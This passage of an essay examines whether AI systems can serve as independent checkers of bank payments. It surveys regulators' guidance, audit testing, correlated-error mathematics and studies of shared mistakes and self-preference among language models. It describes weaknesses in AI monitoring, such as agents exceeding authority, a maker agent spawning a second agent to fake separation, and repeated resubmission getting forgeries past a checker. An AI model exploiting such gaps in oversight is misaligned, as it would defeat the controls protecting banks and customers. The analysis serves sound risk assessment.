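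The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has warned about AI agents that act without enough supervision. Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* lists the risks FINRA found through monitoring and discussions with firms. Agents may start actions "without meaningful human validation", or exceed their authority if a firm has not set and enforced clear limits and approval steps. FINRA is also concerned about whether anyone can audit what agents do.

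This warning is mainly about AI acting as the maker. The concern is a lack of *human* validation, so approval by a second agent would not obviously remove it. The word "meaningful" suggests that a human checker who approves whatever the software prepares, as can happen under B and D, is not enough either.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Firms must work out which of these activities require authorisation, a word the FCA uses for a regulator's permission to carry on a regulated business, not for approval of a payment. A supplier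 could hold every necessary licence even if its software had no standing as a bank's second approver. The FCA focuses largely on personal agents for consumers, so its expectations bear only indirectly on a bank's own payments to suppliers.

*Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) worked on with a Cambridge research initiative, distinguishes between an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. The distinction is useful, though the paper is neither guidance nor official policy. An AI system may be able to compare an invoice with a purchase order, and it may have a login that can release payments, even though nobody at the bank has decided that it should approve a 250,000-dollar payment.

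Suppose an administrator gives an AI monitor the same permissions as the human checkers because that is the quickest way to let it see the payments. The bank still calls it a monitor, but it can now authorise payments. To know whether an AI can only monitor payments or also authorise them, the bank must look at its permissions as well as its stated role.

Many national authorities give more general guidance. The FSB cites examples from Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada, and summarizes the authorities' message as strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially for high-risk uses. These principles are so broad that they could justify either a ban on AI checkers or a careful trial of them.

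### What an auditor would ask

A bank's internal auditors report on whether its controls work, and its external auditors may rely on those controls when they examine the accounts. Even if a supervisor accepted an AI checker in principle, both groups of auditors would want evidence that the bank's own checker had worked throughout the year.

#### An automated control or a judgement?

Auditors usually test automated controls differently from controls that depend on judgement. For a validation rule such as an employee's payment limit, an auditor can try one payment below the limit and one above it, confirm that the bank controls changes to the program, and rely on the rule until it changes. For a human checker, the auditor samples decisions from across the year, because the checker may be more careful at some times than at others. The auditor also asks what the checker compares, what would make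 them refuse, and whether they know enough to notice a problem.

A language model has features of both automated and manual controls. It runs automatically and doesn't get tired, but it interprets documents, and it may reach different conclusions about two similar invoices, or about the same invoice seen twice. An auditor who treated it as a validation rule would test it far too little. It would be better to test its judgement on many cases, as for a person, and to test the controls over its software as well.

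A random sample of real payments is a poor test of whether an AI reviewer catches fraud. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 60 has only about a 0.6% chance of containing one. The auditor might learn that the system approves good payments without delay, but would learn almost nothing about whether it catches forged invoices. To test that, the auditor needs payments with known faults, such as an altered account number, a duplicate invoice or a mismatched purchase order.

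The number of test cases limits what the auditor can conclude. If the system misses a proportion *p* of faulty payments, and each test is independent, the chance that it catches all *n* faulty payments in a test set is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that misses 5% would catch all 60 in a set of 60 about 4.6% of the time. A perfect score on 60 cases is therefore reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below about 5%, which may be too high for large payments. Similar evidence for a miss rate below about 1% would require about 300 cases without a miss. Both estimates assume that the test forgeries are as convincing as the ones thieves will send.

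Another problem arises when a system gives different answers about the same payment. Suppose it rejects a particular forged invoice nine times out of ten, and a dishonest maker can resubmit the invoice after each refusal. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. An auditor should find out what happens to a rejected payment. If it goes to an employee, one refusal is enough to bring the forgery to someone's attention, but if it just returns to the maker, a fairly good checker may offer poor protection.

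#### Evidence that a review took place

The system's record of a human checker's approval proves only that someone used his login to click a button. A note that the checker called the supplier, with the phone number he called and the name of the person who answered, would be better evidence.

An AI system can keep much fuller records than a human checker. The FSB recommends monitoring and documenting the main steps an agent takes, possibly including its reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome. For the cash-machine payment, an auditor would want the exact invoice and purchase order the system received, its instructions, the model version, its answer and any outside source it consulted. The auditor can then at least establish whether the system received the documents it was supposed to compare.

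A system may receive a document and still not use it properly. The record may include a confident explanation that the account number "matches the supplier's details", when the system had only compared the form with the fraudulent email. The auditor can test this by rerunning the check with only the account number changed. If the system approves the wrong number as readily, its explanation is worthless as evidence that it checked the number properly, whereas a refusal suggests that the number evidently affected the decision. For this test, the bank must have kept the original inputs and still be able to run the same version of the model. Even then, the auditor may need several runs to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation.

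The FSB advises firms to investigate people who consistently approve agents' recommendations unchanged, since they may be rubber-stamping. The same analysis is worth doing for an AI checker, but a high approval rate is ambiguous, because a good checker will also approve nearly all payments if nearly all are sound. An auditor can tell a good checker from one that approves everything by adding faulty payments to the ordinary queue and seeing which ones the checker stops.

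The auditor must also establish that maker and checker were separate, and a log with two usernames is weak evidence. The FSB describes a scenario from a British industry group, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, in which an attacker uses AI to bypass a firm's controls and create staff accounts, then uses the accounts for theft, fraud and unauthorised transactions. With two such accounts, the attacker could presumably enter a payment under one name and approve it under the other. Separation is also in doubt if a maker agent can start a second agent and give it a new name. The FSB recommends assigning each agent its own identifier, which helps with tracing but does not establish who controls the agent.

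#### When the model changes

An auditor's results apply to the system the auditor tested. If a bank tests its AI checker in March and the supplier replaces the underlying model in June, the March tests provide little assurance about payments in July. The new model may be better on average and still miss a type of forgery that the old one caught. When a validation rule changes, a programmer can usually find the changed lines and test their effects, but a change to a large model can affect its answers in ways that nobody can find by reading the code.

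The bank can also change the checker without replacing the model, by rewriting its instructions, connecting it to a different list of suppliers or raising the confidence score at which it refers a payment to an employee. An auditor would expect a record of each change, the name of the person who approved it and the results of tests run before it took effect.

The FSB sensibly advises firms to track when people override an AI system and use what they learn to improve it, but every improvement makes earlier test results less reliable. To address this, it advises firms to monitor changing systems more often and more intensively, and to tell the relevant staff about updates.

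A bank could keep improving the system and still test it reliably by running a fixed set of faulty payments through each new version before it goes live. It should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 297 of 300 forged invoices, but the three that the new one misses all contain changes of bank details. The new version may be much worse at stopping one of the most expensive frauds. The bank should also add new cases from time to time, because staff who repeatedly adjust the system to pass the same 300 may improve its score on them more than its ability to catch other faulty payments.

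All of this depends on knowing when the model has changed. The FSB advises firms to ask outside suppliers how much people will oversee the release of new versions. JPMorgan Chase wants firms to consider how an agent would respond if a model it depends on behaved differently after an update. The GFMA asks the FSB to encourage suppliers to disclose material changes promptly, and warns that banks may lack the bargaining power to require this by contract.

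A bank that cannot get such a commitment could run its test cases every day and look for sudden changes in the answers. If it finds one, it can send payments to human checkers until it has tested the new version. It would then need enough people who still know how to check a payment, and DIGIT notes that the FSB counts the loss of staff skills among the risks of adopting AI.

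## How shared errors reduce the value of a second check

An auditor who tests an AI checker by itself learns how often it makes mistakes, but the bank also needs to know how often the checker and the maker get the same payment wrong. Even if both systems have excellent test results, the second adds little protection if they fail on the same payments.

### Two error rates and a correlation

Suppose a maker and a checker both use the bank's records to work out what each payment should be. The maker gets 1% of payments wrong and the checker gets 5% wrong. Assume for now that the checker catches the maker's error whenever the checker is right.

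The maker's and checker's errors are statistically independent if the checker is equally likely to err whether or not the maker got the payment wrong. If the maker errs on 1% of payments and the checker on 5%, both err on 1% × 5% = 0.05% of them. In 10,000 payments, the maker makes 100 errors on average, and the checker misses 5 of them.

Correlated errors need a second term. Let *p* be the maker's error rate, *q* the checker's, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the two tend to err on the same payments. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use a formula that works for any two yes-or-no events:

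chance that both err = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If two checks have error rates of 1% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on an average of 5 payments in 10,000. A correlation of 0.2 between their errors adds about 43 more (0.2 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2 × 0.0217 ≈ 0.0043).

| Correlation *r* | Payments in 10,000 that both get wrong | Maker's errors caught, out of 100 |
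|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 73 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 30 |
| About 0.44 (the maximum) | 100 | 0 |

The checker's own error rate is 5% in every row, so testing the checker alone would not reveal any difference between the rows. At a correlation of 0.2, the checker catches no more of the maker's errors than an independent checker who gets 48% of payments wrong. Halving the checker's error rate to 2.5% while *r* stays at 0.2 cuts the 48 shared errors to about 34, whereas halving the correlation cuts them to 27.

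Correlations can often be as high as 1, but here that would require the maker and checker to both be wrong on about 222 payments, and the maker is wrong on only 100. With these error rates, the highest possible *r* is about 0.44, at which the checker misses every error the maker makes. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore nearly halfway to a useless check. Because *r* can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal, it is risky to compare checkers with different error rates by their correlations alone.

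Banks already use a rearranged version of this formula to measure how often two borrowers default together. In *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model*, Frye (2008) criticises risk managers who estimate correlation from borrowers' asset values and never compare the resulting forecasts with actual defaults. A bank could make a similar mistake by assuming that two AI systems have a low correlation because they come from different suppliers. A better approach would be to have people establish the right answer for a large set of payments, then count how many both systems got wrong.

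### When both are wrong but disagree

In blind re-performance, the checker works out the answer without seeing the maker's, and the bank then compares the two. An error gets through only if both arrive at the same wrong answer (a same-answer failure). Suppose the account number for the cash-machine supplier ends in 4471, but the maker enters 4417 and the checker reads it as 4477. Both are wrong, but the bank holds the payment because their answers differ.

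Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, distinguish identical wrong outputs from different ones but count both as failures. They were writing at NASA about software for critical functions such as flight control, and they assumed that nobody could step in and recover from a failure even if the system detected it. A bank, however, can usually hold a payment until an employee checks it.

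Some safety systems can also stop safely when their two programs disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the wing slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which run two different programs on separate processors. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

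How often two wrong answers match depends on what caused them. Two people who mistype an account number will rarely type the same wrong number. But if maker and checker both copy the number from the same fraudulent email, they will agree exactly. When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether the bank has already paid an invoice, two wrong answers always match. Blind re-performance therefore catches unrelated slips well but is much worse at catching errors with a shared cause.

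The comparison also creates work. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, the checker gets about 452 payments wrong that the maker got right. The comparison stops these along with the 52 real errors, so an employee has to look at more than 500 payments, most of which were entered correctly.

### When the checker only approves or rejects

Ordinary four-eyes approval produces no second account number to compare, so whenever the checker approves a wrong payment, the result is a joint failure.

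The checker's error rate can be split into a miss rate, *m*, for wrong payments and a false alarm rate for correct ones. If the maker's error rate is *p*, the chance that both maker and checker fail on a payment is *p* × *m*. This formula needs no correlation term because *m* covers only payments the maker got wrong. If the maker gets 100 of 10,000 payments wrong, a checker with a 5% miss rate lets 5 of them through, and one with a 48% miss rate lets 48 through.

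A checker's overall accuracy can be badly misleading. Because the maker gets 99% of payments right, a checker that approves everything is also right about 99% of them, but it misses every error.

The miss rate also has to be measured on the errors that this particular maker makes. A checker might stop 95% of the forged invoices that an auditor plants but only half of an AI maker's misreadings, if it tends to misread the same invoices. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make the same point about code that checks other code. The value of the check depends on how likely it is to fail at the same time as the program it guards.

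One cited experiment used a system that professional programmers had built to commercial standards. A test accepted or rejected the main program's output, and a second program took over after a rejection. This arrangement prevented about 70% of the main program's failures. The other 30% could include failures that the test caught but the second program also got wrong, so that figure may overstate how often the test missed a failure.

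### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why different versions of a program are unlikely to fail independently, even if separate teams write them. Engineers who commissioned several versions used to hope that teams who never spoke to each other would avoid failures in common.

One model starts from all the programs that developers might write for a task. The difficulty of a case is the proportion of these programs that would fail on it. Building two systems separately is like drawing two programs at random from this population. If 10% of the programs fail on a certain invoice, the chance that both systems fail on it is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

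Now suppose that 10% of payments are hard in this way, perhaps because the invoices are ambiguous, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each system then has an overall error rate of 1%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of payments. But both fail on 1% of the hard payments, which is 0.1% of all payments, or ten times as many, even though neither system has influenced the other. If the maker fails, the payment must be a hard one, so the checker's chance of failing on it is 10% rather than 1%.

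In general, the chance that both systems fail is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between cases. The variance here is 0.09%, which explains the gap between 0.01% and 0.1%. It is zero only if every case is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. For the same average error rate, both systems fail together more often when the difficulty is concentrated in fewer cases. If half of all programs failed on 2% of payments and none failed on the others, the average error rate would still be 1%, but both systems would fail on 50 payments in 10,000.

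Two copies of a program that always gives the same answer to the same case are worse still, because both get the same 100 payments wrong. A maker and checker that share a foundation model could fall anywhere between this extreme and the result for separately built systems, depending on how much their instructions and information differ.

The correlation *r* depends on the mix of payments as well as on the systems, which is a weakness of the formula. In the example with 10% hard payments, *r* is about 0.09 over all payments but zero among the hard payments alone, because the two systems fail independently on those. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe how joint failures vary from case to case.

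Thieves do not send a random mix of payments, so a joint failure rate measured on ordinary payments may greatly underestimate how often both systems would miss a deliberate attack. A thief who learned which invoices were hard and sent only those would get past both systems 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. If half of all programs got each hard invoice wrong, the thief would succeed 25% of the time.

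In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population, so the same cases are hard for both. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the two programs come from different development methods, each with its own hard cases. The chance that both fail is then the product of the two average error rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

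Suppose the maker and checker use different methods, and each makes errors only on the 10% of payments that are hard for it, with a 10% error rate on those. If the same payments are hard for both, they fail together on 10 payments in 10,000. If half of the hard payments are the same, they fail together on 5. If none are the same, they never fail together, which is better than if their errors were independent.

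Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They also warned that a very different second method may be so much less accurate that the pair does worse than two systems built by the better method. Even so, some difference in which cases the two methods tend to get wrong should usually help, provided it doesn't reduce accuracy much.

### The experiment with 27 programs

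Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. They wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

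The researchers then ran every program on a million further tests and compared its 241 outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

The programs' failures were far from independent. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large.

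The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on fewer than one test in a thousand, but its failures included all 323 of those, so as a checker for program 8 it would have been wrong every time it was needed. Program 9, also from Virginia, failed on 53 tests, none of which program 20 failed. A bank therefore can't tell from an average over many systems how much the failures of the two it has bought overlap.

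Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to the same misunderstanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test that the second did. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

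The count of 1,255 includes tests on which the programs gave different wrong answers, so comparing their outputs might have exposed some of these failures. The programs were short, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson had cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

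*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle enclosing three points but calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

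Changing the supplier often did not change which tests failed. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same tests. The experiment shows different AI systems arriving separately at the same misconception. It does not measure how often language models agree when they read invoices, because these programs did a fixed calculation.

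Redundancy still helped in both experiments. Littlewood and colleagues report that with majority voting, the average trio of the students' programs is about ten times as reliable as the average single program. For the agents' programs, Ron and colleagues found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A correlated check can also be worth having when a bank requires maker and checker to agree instead of taking a majority vote, since catching 52 errors out of 100 is much better than catching none. Reliability varied a lot around the averages, however, and some trios of the students' programs were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

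## Whether language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies often get the same questions wrong, and their wrong answers match more often than random guessing would produce. Most of this evidence comes from exams and general-knowledge questions, so it is harder to say how much shared mistakes would weaken an AI checker. Researchers also measure different things. Some report how often two models err on the same question, while others report how often the models' answers match on questions both got wrong. The first measure matters for a checker that only approves or rejects payments. Both matter for blind re-performance, in which the checker redoes the work without seeing the original result.

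### A comparison of 350 models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made one of the broadest comparisons in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers to multiple-choice exams from two public leaderboards, which rank models by score. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models' answers to 14,042. The researchers also asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

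The exam comparison used only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. On Hugging Face, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. The random figures differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the Helm questions have four.

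Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. On questions like these, a bank that bought its maker from Google and its checker from Writer would have gained almost nothing from the second supplier.

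The researchers then estimated what makes wrong answers match. A shared developer raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture, the model's underlying design, raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also matched more often. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 points more often, after allowing for a shared developer.

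A bank may still be better off with more accurate models, even if their mistakes match more often. Suppose two average models both miss 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 12% of all questions. Two better models might both miss only 10% and give the same wrong answer on 73% of those, or about 7% of all questions. The better pair gives the same wrong answer less often, but its agreement is weaker evidence of a right answer than its accuracy suggests.

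The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how much of the matching comes from the models' similarity. Exam writers usually make one wrong option more tempting than the rest, so two students who had never met might both choose it. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, and that more accurate models may prefer them. Two models checking a bank's payments could still make the same mistake for this reason, because a forger also tries to make the wrong answer tempting.

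Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives each option. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

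### Asking the same model twice

If the maker and checker run on the same foundation model, the checker would probably make most of the same errors as the maker. The two would not behave identically, even with the same instructions, because language models' output is usually partly random.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how strongly errors were correlated in a group of six models with similar accuracy. When Chen asked the best model the same questions again, its errors had a correlation of 0.80 with those in its first answers. The average correlation between different models was 0.42. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities, with correlations of 0.91 for the same model and 0.59 for different ones. On this evidence, using the same model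 as maker and checker is the worst choice, but using different models removes only part of the overlap in errors.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined how far a bank could trust a model that keeps giving the same answer. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. On that exam, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of the participants' results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

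The participants wrote their own instructions, so the test also gives some idea of whether rewording helps. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. However, only two or three people tried a typical question, and other wordings might have worked better.

Two wrong answers match less often when a model writes its own answer instead of choosing an option. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program should do. When two specifications by the same model were both wrong, they had the same meaning about 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Writing the two in different formal languages cut this to 22% and 6%. Blind re-performance might therefore catch some errors even when the maker and checker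 are the same model.

### Buying from one supplier or two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven suppliers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

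All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. It was only 0.047 higher for models from the same supplier than for models from different ones, and this difference is a rough estimate because the panel included only two same-supplier pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different suppliers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

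Kohli estimates that people's errors overlapped less than the models' did. That comparison favours people, because the answer that most of the same people gave counted as correct. If most of them misread a sentence, their misreading did not count as an error.

An experiment by researchers at Columbia University and the bank Capital One comes closer to a checker's task. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. They used 15 models from five families, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their internal parameters. The claims were about things such as how numbers compare, what a short passage contains and whether a film review is positive.

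The researchers read each model's answer and also trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families.

| Test | Correlation, same supplier or family | Correlation, different supplier or family |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, 15 models, mixed exams | 0.53 | 0.46 |
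| Chen, 15 models, harder exam | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, 9 models, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, 15 models, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Changing suppliers lowered the correlation in every row, but usually only slightly. The study of small models' estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues argue that even their larger reduction has little practical value. With the probe that produced it, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families. With another type of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of the two models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family.

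Their argument depends on how often the models err. These models accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims, so two of them would often have been wrong together even if their errors had been independent. In the earlier payment example, the maker errs on 1% of payments and the checker on 5%, and nearly all of their joint errors come from the correlation. Lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 in the formula used there would cut joint errors by about a quarter, from about 83 to 61 in 10,000 payments, whereas Gorbett and colleagues saw a reduction of at best a tenth. If the correlations are similar when errors are rare, a different supplier may therefore help a bank more than their results suggest.

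Shared errors can also come from the way a task is worded. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), language models guessed the coefficients of statistical models, which describe how strongly each variable relates to an outcome when the others stay fixed. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were correlated at 0.96 across 34 coefficients. The language models had apparently estimated each variable's overall relationship with the outcome instead. After the researchers removed this common component, the correlation fell on real data but persisted in a test with randomised data. If a maker and checker both misunderstand an instruction such as "pay the outstanding balance", clearer wording might help more than using a model from a different supplier.

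### Forecasts from three suppliers

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports much higher correlations between the errors of different suppliers' models than most of the exam studies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro already knew the outcomes, and defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

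Some of the questions dated back to 2019, so the models might have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. The filter would miss a question whose answer only one or two of the models had learned.

The way Spiro measured errors causes a bigger problem, because both models' errors depend on the same outcome. Two programs that chose their forecasts at random, independently of each other, would still have correlated errors, because both forecasts would be too low whenever the answer was yes and too high whenever it was no. If their forecasts averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the questions turned out yes, the correlation would be about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 between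 real models is therefore weak evidence that they share particular misconceptions.

Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The comparison is fair only if the earlier researchers measured errors in the same way. The average forecasts are better evidence of a shared tendency, since all three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points.

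Ding tested whether newer models from two suppliers choose the same wrong answers. On 46 science questions, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model choosing some options more often than others, which makes them a fairer baseline than random guessing. Chance probably doesn't explain the first two results, but it could explain the one for Opus. One more or one fewer match would change any of these percentages by about 7 or 8 points, so the percentages don't establish which Claude model would make the best checker for GPT-4.1. Ding describes the comparison as exploratory.

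### Favouring familiar answers

An AI checker could approve an AI maker's mistake for two reasons. If a supplier dates an invoice 03/04, meaning 4 March, and both systems read it as 3 April, the checker would have made the mistake even if it had worked alone. The checker might also be able to find the right date but still approve the wrong one because the maker's explanation resembles what it would have written. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. Hiding the maker's explanation should prevent this favouritism, but it would not correct a shared misreading.

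In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the exam. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked.

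Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge without an answer key will also accept a wrong answer if it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues showed that shared errors alone can inflate marks. They used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models, and less accurate models scored too highly, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key. A preference for a certain writing style could not explain this, because the answers were all multiple choice.

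*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating favouritism. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers. Each family's judge supported that family's answers more than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

With the quality of the answers held constant, the Qwen and Yi judges were each biased towards their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Simply comparing how much each judge likes its own family's answers with how much it likes the others' is misleading. It makes Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi hardly biased at all, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

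Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and when Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. The order of the answers was an even bigger problem, since swapping them changed the judge's choice in 55% of comparisons. A bank that asks an AI checker to choose between two versions of a payment should therefore show it the two versions in both orders.

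Studies disagree on whether models favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so deleting the maker's name from a payment form would probably achieve little. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, while 9 marked them down, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all, and 3 showed almost no bias.

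Results for model families also differ. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. In 7,489 decisions, they were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. Judging whether a response is acceptable is closer to a checker's decision to approve or reject than ranking responses is. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for a similar preference among judges of answers from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M and found none. A bank would have to test its own pair of systems, because it can't assume even the direction of the bias.

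### Flawed questions and missing tasks

If an exam's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found clear examples in an earlier study of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, an exam of more than 12,000 questions. Every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would produce, and all 37 missed the same 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

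Bradley considers questions with wrong answers in the key exceptional, and they can't account for agreement across thousands of errors. But they matter more as models improve. Suppose an exam's answer key is wrong on 1% of the questions. Those mistakes account for at most one in 20 of the apparent errors of a model that appears to miss 20% of the questions, but up to half for a model that appears to miss 2%. Some of the growing similarity between accurate models may therefore come from errors in the answer keys.

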